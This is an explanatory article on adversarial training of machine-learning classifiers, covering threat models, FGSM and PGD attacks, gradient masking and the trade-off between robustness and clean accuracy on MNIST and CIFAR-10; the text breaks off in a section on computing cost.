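# Adversarial training: robustness gains in image, language and genomic models, and the cost in clean accuracy

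## How adversarial training works and how its gains and costs are counted

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models more reliable on inputs that someone has deliberately altered. In ordinary training, a program runs a model on many examples with known answers and adjusts it until its outputs fit them. In adversarial training, before each adjustment, a search procedure alters the training inputs, within set limits, to make the current model do as badly on them as possible. The program then adjusts the model using the altered inputs and their correct answers. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers in the 2010s and have since applied it to text, chat models and DNA sequences. It usually makes a model much harder to mislead, but it also tends to make the model somewhat worse on ordinary inputs. Much of the debate about the method is over how large that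 loss is.

### Classifiers, attacks and budgets

A classifier is a function that takes an input, written as a list of numbers, and returns a score for each possible label. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the list has 3,072 entries, three brightness values per pixel. The scores depend on the classifier's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large network has millions of them or more. The loss measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice of loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Training moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, and repeats this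 many thousands of times.

An attack uses gradients as training does, but it holds the weights fixed and changes the input (Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson, 2018, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, notes from an MIT lecture by Aleksander Mądry). For an image, the gradient has one entry per pixel value, and the attacker changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. In the example from the notes, a network labels a photograph of a pig as an airliner after changes too small for the eye to catch. An input altered on purpose, within set limits, so that a model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example.

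A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to change. Without limits on the changes, an attacker could swap the pig for a picture of an actual airliner, and the label "airliner" would be correct. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model, a defence is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. The attacker may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label. An attack on a malware detector might count only if the detector passes a malicious program as harmless. A "white-box" attacker has the model and all its weights, while a "black-box" attacker can at most send it queries or work from related models and data. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a secret method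 seldom stays secret.

Most of the literature limits the attacker by requiring the distance between the original input and the altered one to be at most ε, the perturbation budget. Under ℓ∞, the distance image researchers use most, no pixel value may change by more than ε. A common setting is 8/255, which lets each value shift by up to eight levels on a 256-level brightness scale. Another distance, ℓ2, limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly. Because the two distances measure different things, a budget of 0.5 in ℓ2 is not comparable to a budget of 0.5 in ℓ∞.

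Every budget rests on the assumption that changes this small leave the true label unchanged. That is hard to dispute for photographs and a small ε, but less safe for DNA. In *GenoArmory*, a benchmark of attacks on DNA models, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) define an adversarial sequence in the same way, as a string of the letters A, T, C and G within distance ε of the original that the model gets wrong. But they also note that changing a single letter can have substantial biological consequences. If the change alters what the sequence does, the model's new answer may be correct.

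### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for the weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

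Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input with correct label y, 𝒟 for the population the data come from, and δ for the change the attacker adds. The inner maximisation finds the allowed change to each input that raises the loss L the most. The outer minimisation chooses the weights that make the average of these worst losses over the data as low as possible. This form is much older than deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Mądry and colleagues trace it to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the 1930s and 1940s. *Robust Alignment* (2026) still defines adversarial training by this min-max problem, and says the method is widely recognised as the most effective practical way to make a network robust.

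In practice the training program repeats a short loop:

1. Take a batch of training inputs with their correct labels.
2. With the weights frozen, search for the change to each input, within the budget, that raises the loss the most.
3. Unfreeze the weights and take one ordinary training step on the altered inputs, keeping the original labels.

The weights are slightly different for the next batch, so the search has to start again. Adversarial examples made only at the start of training would soon be out of date.

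The second item is the difficult one, because nobody can compute the true maximum of the loss for a large network and the search has to approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses less computation, moving every input value by ε in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and stays within the budget. Each step needs its own gradient computation, so a seven-step search raises the number of gradient computations per weight update from one to eight. This is the main reason adversarial training takes so much computation.

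A training step on the altered inputs may not reduce the worst-case loss, because the worst change to an input can shift when the weights do. For smooth functions, a classical result called Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the worst-case input is also the gradient of the worst-case loss, so the step should reduce that loss. Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, since they have kinks and the search finds only an approximate maximum. The justification for the step is therefore mostly empirical. Mądry and colleagues used it and found that the adversarial loss fell consistently during training.

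The loop above uses only the altered version of each input, but other choices are possible. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the clean and altered versions equal weight in the loss. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, defines the loop broadly enough that the search may run against a different model from the one being trained.

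### Noise, augmentation and GANs

Adding random noise to the training inputs takes less computation than adversarial training but does very little to protect against attacks. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, each weight has size 0.01, and ε is 8/255. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score will raise it by about 0.96. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.02. In this example, training on noise prepares the model only for shifts about fifty times smaller than those an attacker can cause.

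Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with random-noise training on handwritten digits. Under an FGSM attack, a normally trained network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong. Training with random noise of the same maximum size per pixel as the attack gave an error rate of 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

Ordinary data augmentation, which shifts, flips or crops the training images, is more similar to adversarial training. Belyaeva and colleagues point out that augmentation replaces the maximum in the formula with an average over random transformations. Designers choose shifts and crops because such variations will occur in real use, whereas adversarial training uses changes that would almost never occur by chance, because the current model fails on them.

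Adversarial training can also be confused with generative adversarial networks (GANs) because of the shared word. A GAN, introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), trains two competing networks, a generator that produces artificial data and a discriminator that estimates whether a sample is real or generated. The goal is a good generator, whereas adversarial training aims for a robust classifier. The opponent in adversarial training is a search procedure that needs no network of its own and must keep each altered input within ε of a real one. The confusion is a nuisance in genomics, where a search for "adversarial" and "genome" also finds work on generating data, which does not make DNA classifiers robust. For example, Yelmen, Decelle and colleagues (2021), in *Creating artificial human genomes using generative neural networks*, sought substitutes for genetic databases that are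 closed because of privacy concerns, and the review *Generative Adversarial Networks for Omics Data* covers GANs that produce synthetic genotypes.

### Four measures on 1,000 inputs

In a hypothetical evaluation, two image classifiers have the same architecture and training data, but only one was trained adversarially. An evaluator runs both on 1,000 test images, then uses many-step PGD at ε = 8/255 to attack each model on the images it classified correctly.

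| | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered images | 950 | 870 |
| Of those, still correct under attack | 38 | 522 |
| Clean accuracy | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| Robust accuracy | 3.8% | 52.2% |
| Attack success rate | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| Clean-accuracy cost | (baseline) | 8.0 points |

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share of *all* test inputs it still gets right under the stated attack, so the 130 images that the second model misses before the attack also count against it. The attack success rate in the table is the share of initially correct inputs that the attack makes the model get wrong, following *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). For the second model, that is 348 of 870 images, or 40%. With this denominator,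 robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate (0.87 × 0.60 = 0.522).

Other authors divide the same 348 successes by all 1,000 images, which gives a rate of 34.8%. Luo and colleagues, in the DNA benchmark, define attack success as the relative drop in accuracy. Here that is again 40%, because accuracy falls from 87.0% to 52.2%. The two 40% figures agree because the evaluator did not attack the 130 images the model had already misclassified. If the evaluator attacked those as well and ten of them flipped to the correct label, accuracy under attack would be 53.2% and the relative drop 38.9%. The differences are small in this example but could be large for a weak model with many initial errors.

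The drop in clean accuracy is the clean accuracy of a normally trained model minus that of a comparable adversarially trained one. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still calls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness hard to handle. The size of the drop depends on which normal model is used as the baseline. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that papers on robust models almost never give this baseline, so a reader who sees 84% clean accuracy cannot know whether the method lost two points or ten. Bunzel supplied the missing figure for 186 published robust image models. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255, the average drop was 12.0 points against the best normally trained model on record and 7.6 points against a model of the same or similar architecture. The matched comparison isolates the effect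 of the training method. It gave average drops of 3.5 to 17.5 points across four combinations of dataset and budget. About half of those matches use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one; with exact matches only, the range is 4.0 to 14.0 points.

Whether adversarial training is worth losing eight points of clean accuracy depends on how often attacks come and how much harm each error does. In the invented case, if every error does equal harm, the adversarially trained model is the better choice only when attackers alter more than about 14% of the inputs, the point above which it makes fewer errors overall than the normal model. If an error under attack does far more harm than an everyday one, as it might in a malware filter, the threshold is much lower.

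### What a robustness figure needs beside it

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model gets right under *every* allowed change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image models, uses this definition and notes that computing it exactly is intractable in general. Evaluators instead run an attack and count the inputs the model still gets right. A better attack might have caused more errors, so the 52.2% in the table is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

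Mądry and colleagues showed the size of this effect by training one CIFAR-10 network and attacking it in several ways, always with the same ε. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, which fell to 56.1% under single-step FGSM and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. When the attacker had no access to the network and used images prepared against a normally trained copy, accuracy was as high as 86.0%. The same network could therefore be reported as 86% or 46% robust, depending on the attack.

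Reporting accuracy without ε is just as misleading. Uri Shaham, Yutaro Yamada and Sahand Negahban had reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Mädry and colleagues replied that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, on which no classifier can do better than guess. The 70% accuracy was therefore due to the weakness of the attack. Success rates under different threat models also measure different risks and can't be compared directly, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on robots and similar systems.

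An attack success rate needs to be read alongside the same model's clean accuracy. If a classifier gives every input the same label, no alteration can change its output, so its attack success rate is zero, the best possible score. But with ten equally common classes, its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both 10%. Mądry and colleagues saw this failure when they trained very small networks against PGD. The networks ended up predicting one fixed class for every input, although normal training of the same networks could produce an accurate classifier.

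## Handwritten digits in 2015: robustness and clean accuracy rose together

The researchers who first trained deep networks on adversarial examples reported fewer errors on ordinary inputs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ran most of their tests on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, including 10,000 for testing. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make a network classify x + r as l, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l), which penalises both large changes and failure to reach the wrong label. They used L-BFGS, a general optimisation routine that needs many gradient computations, and reran it for different values of c.

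The search succeeded on every image tried. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes a digit hardly readable, still left 51% of a sample of digits correctly classified, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size left none correctly classified. The altered images also misled networks they were not made for. In one test, two networks were trained on separate halves of the training data. The second network misclassified 43% of the images altered to mislead the first, with the changes scaled up to a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size.

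Szegedy and colleagues then mixed a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data of a small network. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for the same network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The error improved only when they also altered the outputs of the network's inner layers, and they described the result as preliminary.

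The attack was too slow for them to go much further. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) later timed it in *DeepFool*, where it took a laptop more than two seconds per MNIST image on one network and more than four on another. At two seconds per image, one pass over the 60,000 training images takes over 33 hours, and training needs many passes, each with new adversarial examples. The single-step FGSM took 10 to 20 milliseconds per image on the same two networks, or about 10 to 20 minutes per pass.

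### How small changes add up

FGSM came out of an argument by Goodfellow and colleagues, in a 2015 conference paper, that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear. Many people had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples sit in pockets of extremely low probability, scattered through the space of images as densely as the rational numbers among the reals.

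Take a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and add a change η to the input x:

$$w^\top(x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

The attacker changes the score most by moving every pixel by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. If the n weights have a mean absolute value of m, the score shifts by εmn. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 0.25 the score can move by 0.25 × 0.01 × 784 = 1.96. If the score is a log-odds and starts at 1, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 73%. Lowering the score by 1.96, to −0.96, reduces that probability to 28%.

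Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. When the researchers increased ε along the attack direction for one digit, the scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answer held over a wide range of ε. This does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Linearity might also explain why adversarial examples transfer, if different networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. On images that both a deep network and a plain linear classifier got wrong, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For a much less linear type of network, the figure was 54.3%.

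Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the argument unconvincing. The attacker's εmn grows with the number of pixels, but so does the ordinary score w·x, so the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, more than fifty times as many, and a linear classifier was no easier to mislead. They also constructed two image classes, one with a black right half and one with a white right half, on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, because an attacker can change its answer only by repainting the right half, which makes the new answer correct. On MNIST, the changes that mislead linear classifiers are plainly visible, unlike those that mislead deep networks on photographs.

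These objections seem right. A large number of pixels is not enough to produce adversarial examples, and 1.96 is a large shift only if typical scores are not much larger. But FGSM doesn't need the full explanation to hold. It needs the loss to be close enough to linear within the budget for one step to cause errors, which anyone can check by running the attack.

### The fast gradient sign method

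FGSM treats the loss J as if it were linear around the input. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, set out the derivation. For a small change η, the loss is approximately J(x) plus the gradient times η. That is again a weighted sum, with the gradient in place of w, so the best change within the budget has the same form:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

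Attackers usually then clip the result so that every pixel keeps a valid value (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*).

FGSM with ε = 0.25 caused a linear classifier to misclassify 99.9% of MNIST test digits. It caused a maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, to misclassify 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This ε allows each pixel to change by a quarter of the brightness range, which would be a large change for a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by noting that MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits.

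For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the true worst case. Write the labels as y = +1 and y = −1, and call y(w·x + b) the margin, which is positive when the answer is correct. The ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)). The attack always lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁, which is the εmn from before. Training on the worst case therefore means minimising the average of

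$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x+b)\big)\Big)$$

A normally trained model of this kind had an error rate of 1.6% when telling 3s from 7s, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%.

The formula resembles L1 weight decay, an older technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but here the penalty is inside the logarithm, so its effect shrinks as the margin grows. With ε‖w‖₁ = 1.96, the attack raises the loss on an image with a margin of 1 from 0.31 to 1.28. At a margin of 6, it raises the loss by only 0.015. L1 weight decay adds the same amount in both cases. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied L1 weight decay to the first layer of the maxout network, a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training data, and smaller coefficients did not improve test accuracy.

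Simple models that cannot reach large margins do not benefit in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended adversarial training only for networks with at least one hidden layer, because a linear classifier cannot keep its output constant around each training image while giving different outputs for different images.

### Training on clean and altered digits

For deep networks they used a loss that combines both versions of each image:

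$$\tilde J(\theta,x,y) = \alpha J(\theta,x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,J\big(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big)$$

They set α to 0.5, their first guess, and did not try other values. Shaham and colleagues estimated that training with a similar single-step procedure takes roughly twice as long as normal training.

Adversarial training cut the maxout network's error on FGSM examples to 17.9%, whereas random noise had barely helped. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested two other defenses. An ensemble of twelve networks, each trained from a different random start, was wrong on 91.1% of examples made against the whole ensemble. A generative model, trained to capture what digits look like as well as to label them, was wrong on 97.5% of adversarial examples.

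Test error on unaltered digits fell too. The baseline, a maxout network with dropout that received the pixels without information about their layout, had an error of 0.94%. Adversarial training lowered it to 0.84%. On 10,000 test digits, that is 84 mistakes instead of 94, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A second experiment gave a larger gain. Goodfellow and colleagues increased each layer from 240 units to 1,600. Trained normally, the larger network had an error of 1.14% and overfitted slightly, meaning that it learned quirks of the training set that do not apply to new digits. They also changed the rule for when to stop training. The usual rule is based on the error on a held-out set of clean images, but that error had nearly levelled off while the error on adversarial versions of the same images was still changing, so they used the adversarial error instead. Four of five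 adversarial training runs then ended at 0.77% and one at 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. They called this the best result reported on this version of MNIST, though statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%.

| Maxout network on MNIST | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Error on FGSM examples, ε = 0.25 | 89.4% | 17.9% |
| Clean error, 240 units per layer | 0.94% | 0.84% |
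| Clean error, 1,600 units per layer | 1.14% | 0.782% (mean of five runs) |

### Was the gain in clean accuracy real?

Other groups soon found similar gains. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) trained their own networks on the same version of MNIST, ten times with each method. The average clean error was 1.11% with normal training and 0.788% with adversarial training under the same kind of per-pixel limit. Shaham and colleagues used a different type of network and a single-step attack. With adversarial training, their clean accuracy rose from 99.09% to 99.33% on MNIST and from 90.79% to 91.36% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

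Miyato and colleagues also found that training with *random* changes, at a size they tuned, reduced the error to 0.843%, most of the way to 0.788%. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported that noise did not reproduce their gain. Resistance to attack needed the worst-case changes, but if Miyato and colleagues are right, much of the improvement on clean digits came from discouraging overfitting, which many kinds of disturbance can do.

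Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) offered the same explanation in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* when they found no such gain on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. Single-step adversarial training lowered clean accuracy there slightly, from 78.4% to 77.6%. They suggested that adversarial training reduces test error when labelled examples are few and overfitting is the main problem. On ImageNet, even the best models still made many mistakes on their training data, so a further constraint could do more harm than good.

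Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the opposite on MNIST when they continued training two trained networks for five passes on FGSM images alone. Clean error rose from 1% to 4.4% on one network and from 1.7% to 4.9% on the other. They blamed the size of the changes, which they thought could turn one digit into another. That may be part of the explanation, but the budgets they reported for these networks were about 0.26 and 0.11, and 0.25 had worked for Goodfellow and colleagues. Unlike Goodfellow and colleagues, they used no clean images, and they kept the same altered images through all five passes instead of making new ones against the changing network. The lack of clean images is probably not the whole explanation either, because Shaham and colleagues also updated their networks only on altered images and still saw an improvement.

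### What the 2015 paper says about a trade-off

Goodfellow and colleagues measured an improvement in clean accuracy, though later work often cites them for the claim that robustness reduces it. Two of their remarks do concern a loss of accuracy. In one, they wrote that no earlier attempt at a robust model had yet succeeded "while maintaining state of the art accuracy on clean inputs". One of those attempts, *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Gu and Rigazio, 2014), penalised networks for reacting strongly to small changes in their inputs, rather than training them on adversarial examples. Clean error on MNIST rose from 1.8% to 2.3%, 1.6% to 2.0% and 0.9% to 1.2% on three of the four networks, and stayed at 2.0% on the fourth. An attacker could still make all four fail every time, but needed somewhat larger changes to do so.

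The other remark, from the analysis of logistic regression, is that "in the underfitting regime, adversarial training will simply worsen underfitting". A model underfits when it cannot fit even its training data well. Its margins are then small or negative, so the penalty in the formula never fades. The paper's maxout networks on MNIST were not underfitting, but the remark fits what Kurakin and colleagues later found on ImageNet.

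Goodfellow and colleagues described a "tradeoff" between ease of training and robustness, rather than between clean accuracy and robustness. Nearly linear networks are easy to train but also easy to attack, while the more non-linear models they tried either resisted attacks or trained well, but not both. They thought better optimisation methods might one day remove the conflict.

### One dataset and a single-step attack

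"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports results for adversarial training only on MNIST. It includes an FGSM attack on a CIFAR-10 network but does not report training one to resist the attack. MNIST is an easy case because a normally trained network already classifies about 99% of the test digits correctly. Its pixels are also nearly binary, so perturbations can be large without changing which digit a person reads.

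When the adversarially trained network misclassified an FGSM example, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%, compared with 97.6% for the normally trained network. A system that sent only low-confidence digits to a person for review would probably have missed many of these errors.

The more serious limit is that Goodfellow and colleagues trained and tested the network with the same single-step attack, FGSM. Adversarial examples made on the normally trained network caused a 19.6% error rate in the adversarially trained one, higher than the 17.9% from examples made directly against it. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without, so FGSM was not finding the worst changes within the budget. Training can also make a single-step attack look weaker than it is. Kurakin and colleagues later found that FGSM computes its changes from the correct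 label in such a regular way that a network can learn to infer the label from them. In the 2015 network, this effect was small, involving at most 79 of 10,000 test digits.

Later researchers showed that networks trained only on FGSM examples fail against multi-step attacks. Wiyatno and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop being useful to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist near the original inputs. When Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against a multi-step attack, it classified 95.6% of FGSM examples correctly at ε = 0.3, compared with 82.1% at ε = 0.25 for the 2015 network.

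## CIFAR-10 in 2018: training against a multi-step attack

Training on single-step examples also failed on photographs when the attacks were stronger. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a large image network, on ImageNet. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each training batch with adversarial versions, made by a single-step attack that moves an image towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. At a budget of 16 brightness levels, accuracy under this attack was 73.9%, compared with 29.5% for a normally trained network, and clean accuracy was only 0.8 points lower. But when the same attack took twenty small steps instead of one large one, the adversarially trained network got 1.5% of the images right, hardly better than the normal network's 0.7%. Training on multi-step examples took far more computation, gave no robustness and significantly lowered clean accuracy.

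When they trained and tested with FGSM instead, accuracy under attack was higher than clean accuracy: 88.7% at a budget of eight levels, against 76.6% on unaltered images. The network had learned to infer the correct label from FGSM's changes, as the 2015 digit network had to a small extent. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. It disappeared when the attack took several steps or did not use the correct label. Label leaking can't explain the 1.5%, because that network was trained with an attack that never used the correct label.

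### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found a second fault in the same ImageNet network. Training against a single-step attack can reach a low loss in two ways. The network can become robust to every change within the budget, as intended, or the loss can become so sharply curved around each image that the gradient no longer points towards the harmful changes. In the second case, the attack produces harmless images that the network classifies easily.

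Suppose brightening a pixel by one level raises the loss slightly, brightening it by eight lowers the loss, and darkening it by eight raises the loss a lot. The gradient at the original image describes only how the loss responds to changes of about one level, so FGSM brightens the pixel by eight and misses the harmful change. This is an example of gradient masking.

To test for it, Tramèr and colleagues moved each image a small random distance before computing the gradient, without increasing the total change allowed. The network's error rate rose from 26.6% under the ordinary single-step attack to 64.8%. An attack that took two gradient steps from the original image raised it only to 58.3%, so a random first step helped the attack more than a gradient step did. Images altered to mislead a different, normally trained network caused an error rate of 36.3%, which was also higher than under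 the single-step attack on the network itself. The 2015 digit network had shown the same warning sign.

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 using FGSM examples with ε = 8/255. It classified 90.3% of clean images and 95.1% of FGSM images correctly, but 0.0% of images altered by multi-step PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have made it look highly robust. The same network trained normally classified 3.5% of PGD images correctly. The FGSM-trained network's accuracy was higher on FGSM images than on clean ones, which points to label leaking.

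### Projected gradient descent, line by line

Mądry and colleagues' remedy was to use PGD inside the training loop. For each image, PGD does the following:

1. Random start: shift every pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Step: compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every pixel value by a fixed step size α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry.
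3. Projection: cut back any total shift larger than ε to exactly ε, and keep every pixel within the valid range.
4. Repeat the step and the projection a set number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and t counting the steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The procedure increases the loss, and "descent" refers to descending on the negative of the loss. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two brightness levels each and a budget of eight levels. Their hardest test used twenty steps.

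Take an image of three pixels with values 120, 60 and 200, the same budget and step size, and made-up gradients:

| | Gradient | Shift before projection | Shift after projection | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | | | +7, −3, +1 | 127, 57, 201 |
| First step | 0.4, −1.1, 0.2 | +9, −5, +3 | +8, −5, +3 | 128, 55, 203 |
| Second step | 0.3, −0.9, −0.5 | +10, −7, +1 | +8, −7, +1 | 128, 53, 201 |

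Only the gradient's signs matter, so the second pixel moves no further than the others despite its larger gradient. The projection stops the first pixel at +8 both times. The third pixel's gradient changes sign after the first step, so PGD reverses the pixel's direction. If the gradient at the original image had the signs +, −, +, FGSM would have moved the third pixel to +8, past the point where brightening it stopped helping the attack.

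PGD can still stop at a peak that isn't the highest, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart, but their losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients will rarely find a much higher loss than PGD does, so a network that resists PGD should resist other gradient attacks too. The evidence comes from a handful of images and doesn't rule out a rare, much higher peak that PGD never reaches.

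### Why training on near-worst examples works

Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights on worst-case inputs. The intuition is that near a maximum of the loss, a small shift in the input hardly changes the loss, so the training step can treat the altered images as fixed even though the worst-case alterations depend on the weights.

A model with one weight w shows what can go wrong when the search does not find the worst input. The model outputs w times its input and should output 1 for the input 1. The loss is the squared error, and the attacker can move the input anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. At w = 0.9, the worst input is 0.5, where the output is 0.45 and the loss is 0.30. A gradient step on that input increases w, and raising w to 1.0 reduces the worst-case loss to 0.25, the lowest possible value.

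But a search that starts at 1.3 climbs to the other end and returns 1.5. The output there is 1.35, which is too high, so the gradient step lowers w. Lowering w to 0.8 reduces the loss on this input from 0.12 to 0.04 but raises the worst-case loss from 0.30 to 0.36. The logged training loss would fall even though the model had become less robust.

Mądry and colleagues' argument therefore relies heavily on the peaks having similar heights. If every peak is almost as high as the highest, the search is unlikely to return an input as unrepresentative as 1.5 is here. Fresh random starts also help in practice, because a later pass over the same image may find a peak that an earlier one missed.

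### Results on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues trained two sizes of a ResNet, a common type of image network. The wide version had layers ten times as wide as the simple one. All the attacks in this table use ε = 8/255:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, normal | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
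| Simple, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, normal | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

For the wide network, PGD training raised accuracy on the 10,000 test images by 42.3 points when PGD altered every image and lowered it by 7.9 points when the images were unaltered. The trained network's accuracy was 50.0% against the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack, so its robustness extended beyond the number of steps used in training. Mądry and colleagues still called that robustness "still far from satisfactory". Independent researchers have since retested the network with other attacks.

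Widening the network mostly helped clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the simple network and 7.9 in the wide one, while the two networks' accuracy under PGD differed by only 2.1 points. Mądry and colleagues argue that a robust classifier needs a larger network because it has to separate the whole boxes of allowed changes around the training images, rather than just the images, which takes a more complicated boundary. Kurakin and colleagues had seen a weaker effect of network size on ImageNet, where single-step training lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points in a deeper network and 0.8 in a shallower one.

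The wide network fitted the attacked *training* images almost perfectly but failed on most attacked test images, so network size was not the only limit. Its average loss on the attacked training images was 0.0218, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct label, compared with a loss of 1.11 for the simple network. The wide network's test errors came mostly from poor generalisation to new images. Researchers have since improved generalisation considerably by using more data and larger networks.

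### Why MNIST was easier

On handwritten digits, PGD training lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 99.2% with normal training to 98.8%. Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 and ε = 0.3, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Accuracy was 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack they ran, which used 100 steps and 20 random restarts.

They found that the network's first layer had learned to threshold the pixels. Because MNIST pixels are nearly binary, a change of 0.3 seldom moves one across a threshold in the middle, so thresholding removes most of the attack. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that rounding the pixels to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. This doesn't work for photographs, because their intermediate brightness values carry information. The MNIST result is therefore weak evidence that networks in general can become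 robust without losing much clean accuracy.

The thresholds also caused some gradient masking. Under ℓ2, PGD could not find adversarial examples even at a budget of 4.5, large enough to change what some digits look like. An attack that uses only the network's decisions, not its gradients, showed that the network was much weaker than this suggested, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that PGD had overestimated its ℓ2 robustness. PGD training reduces the risk of gradient masking but does not eliminate it.

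### The computing cost and how to reduce it

Seven-step PGD multiplies the computation of training by eight, so training runs were long. In *Fast is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed Mądry and colleagues' published CIFAR-10 code on a single consumer graphics card. One pass over the training data took 24 minutes, and the full 205 passes took nearly 83 hours. An earlier shortcut, "free" adversarial training, computes the gradients for the image and the weights together and reuses each batch several times. It still took more than 11 hours on the same card.

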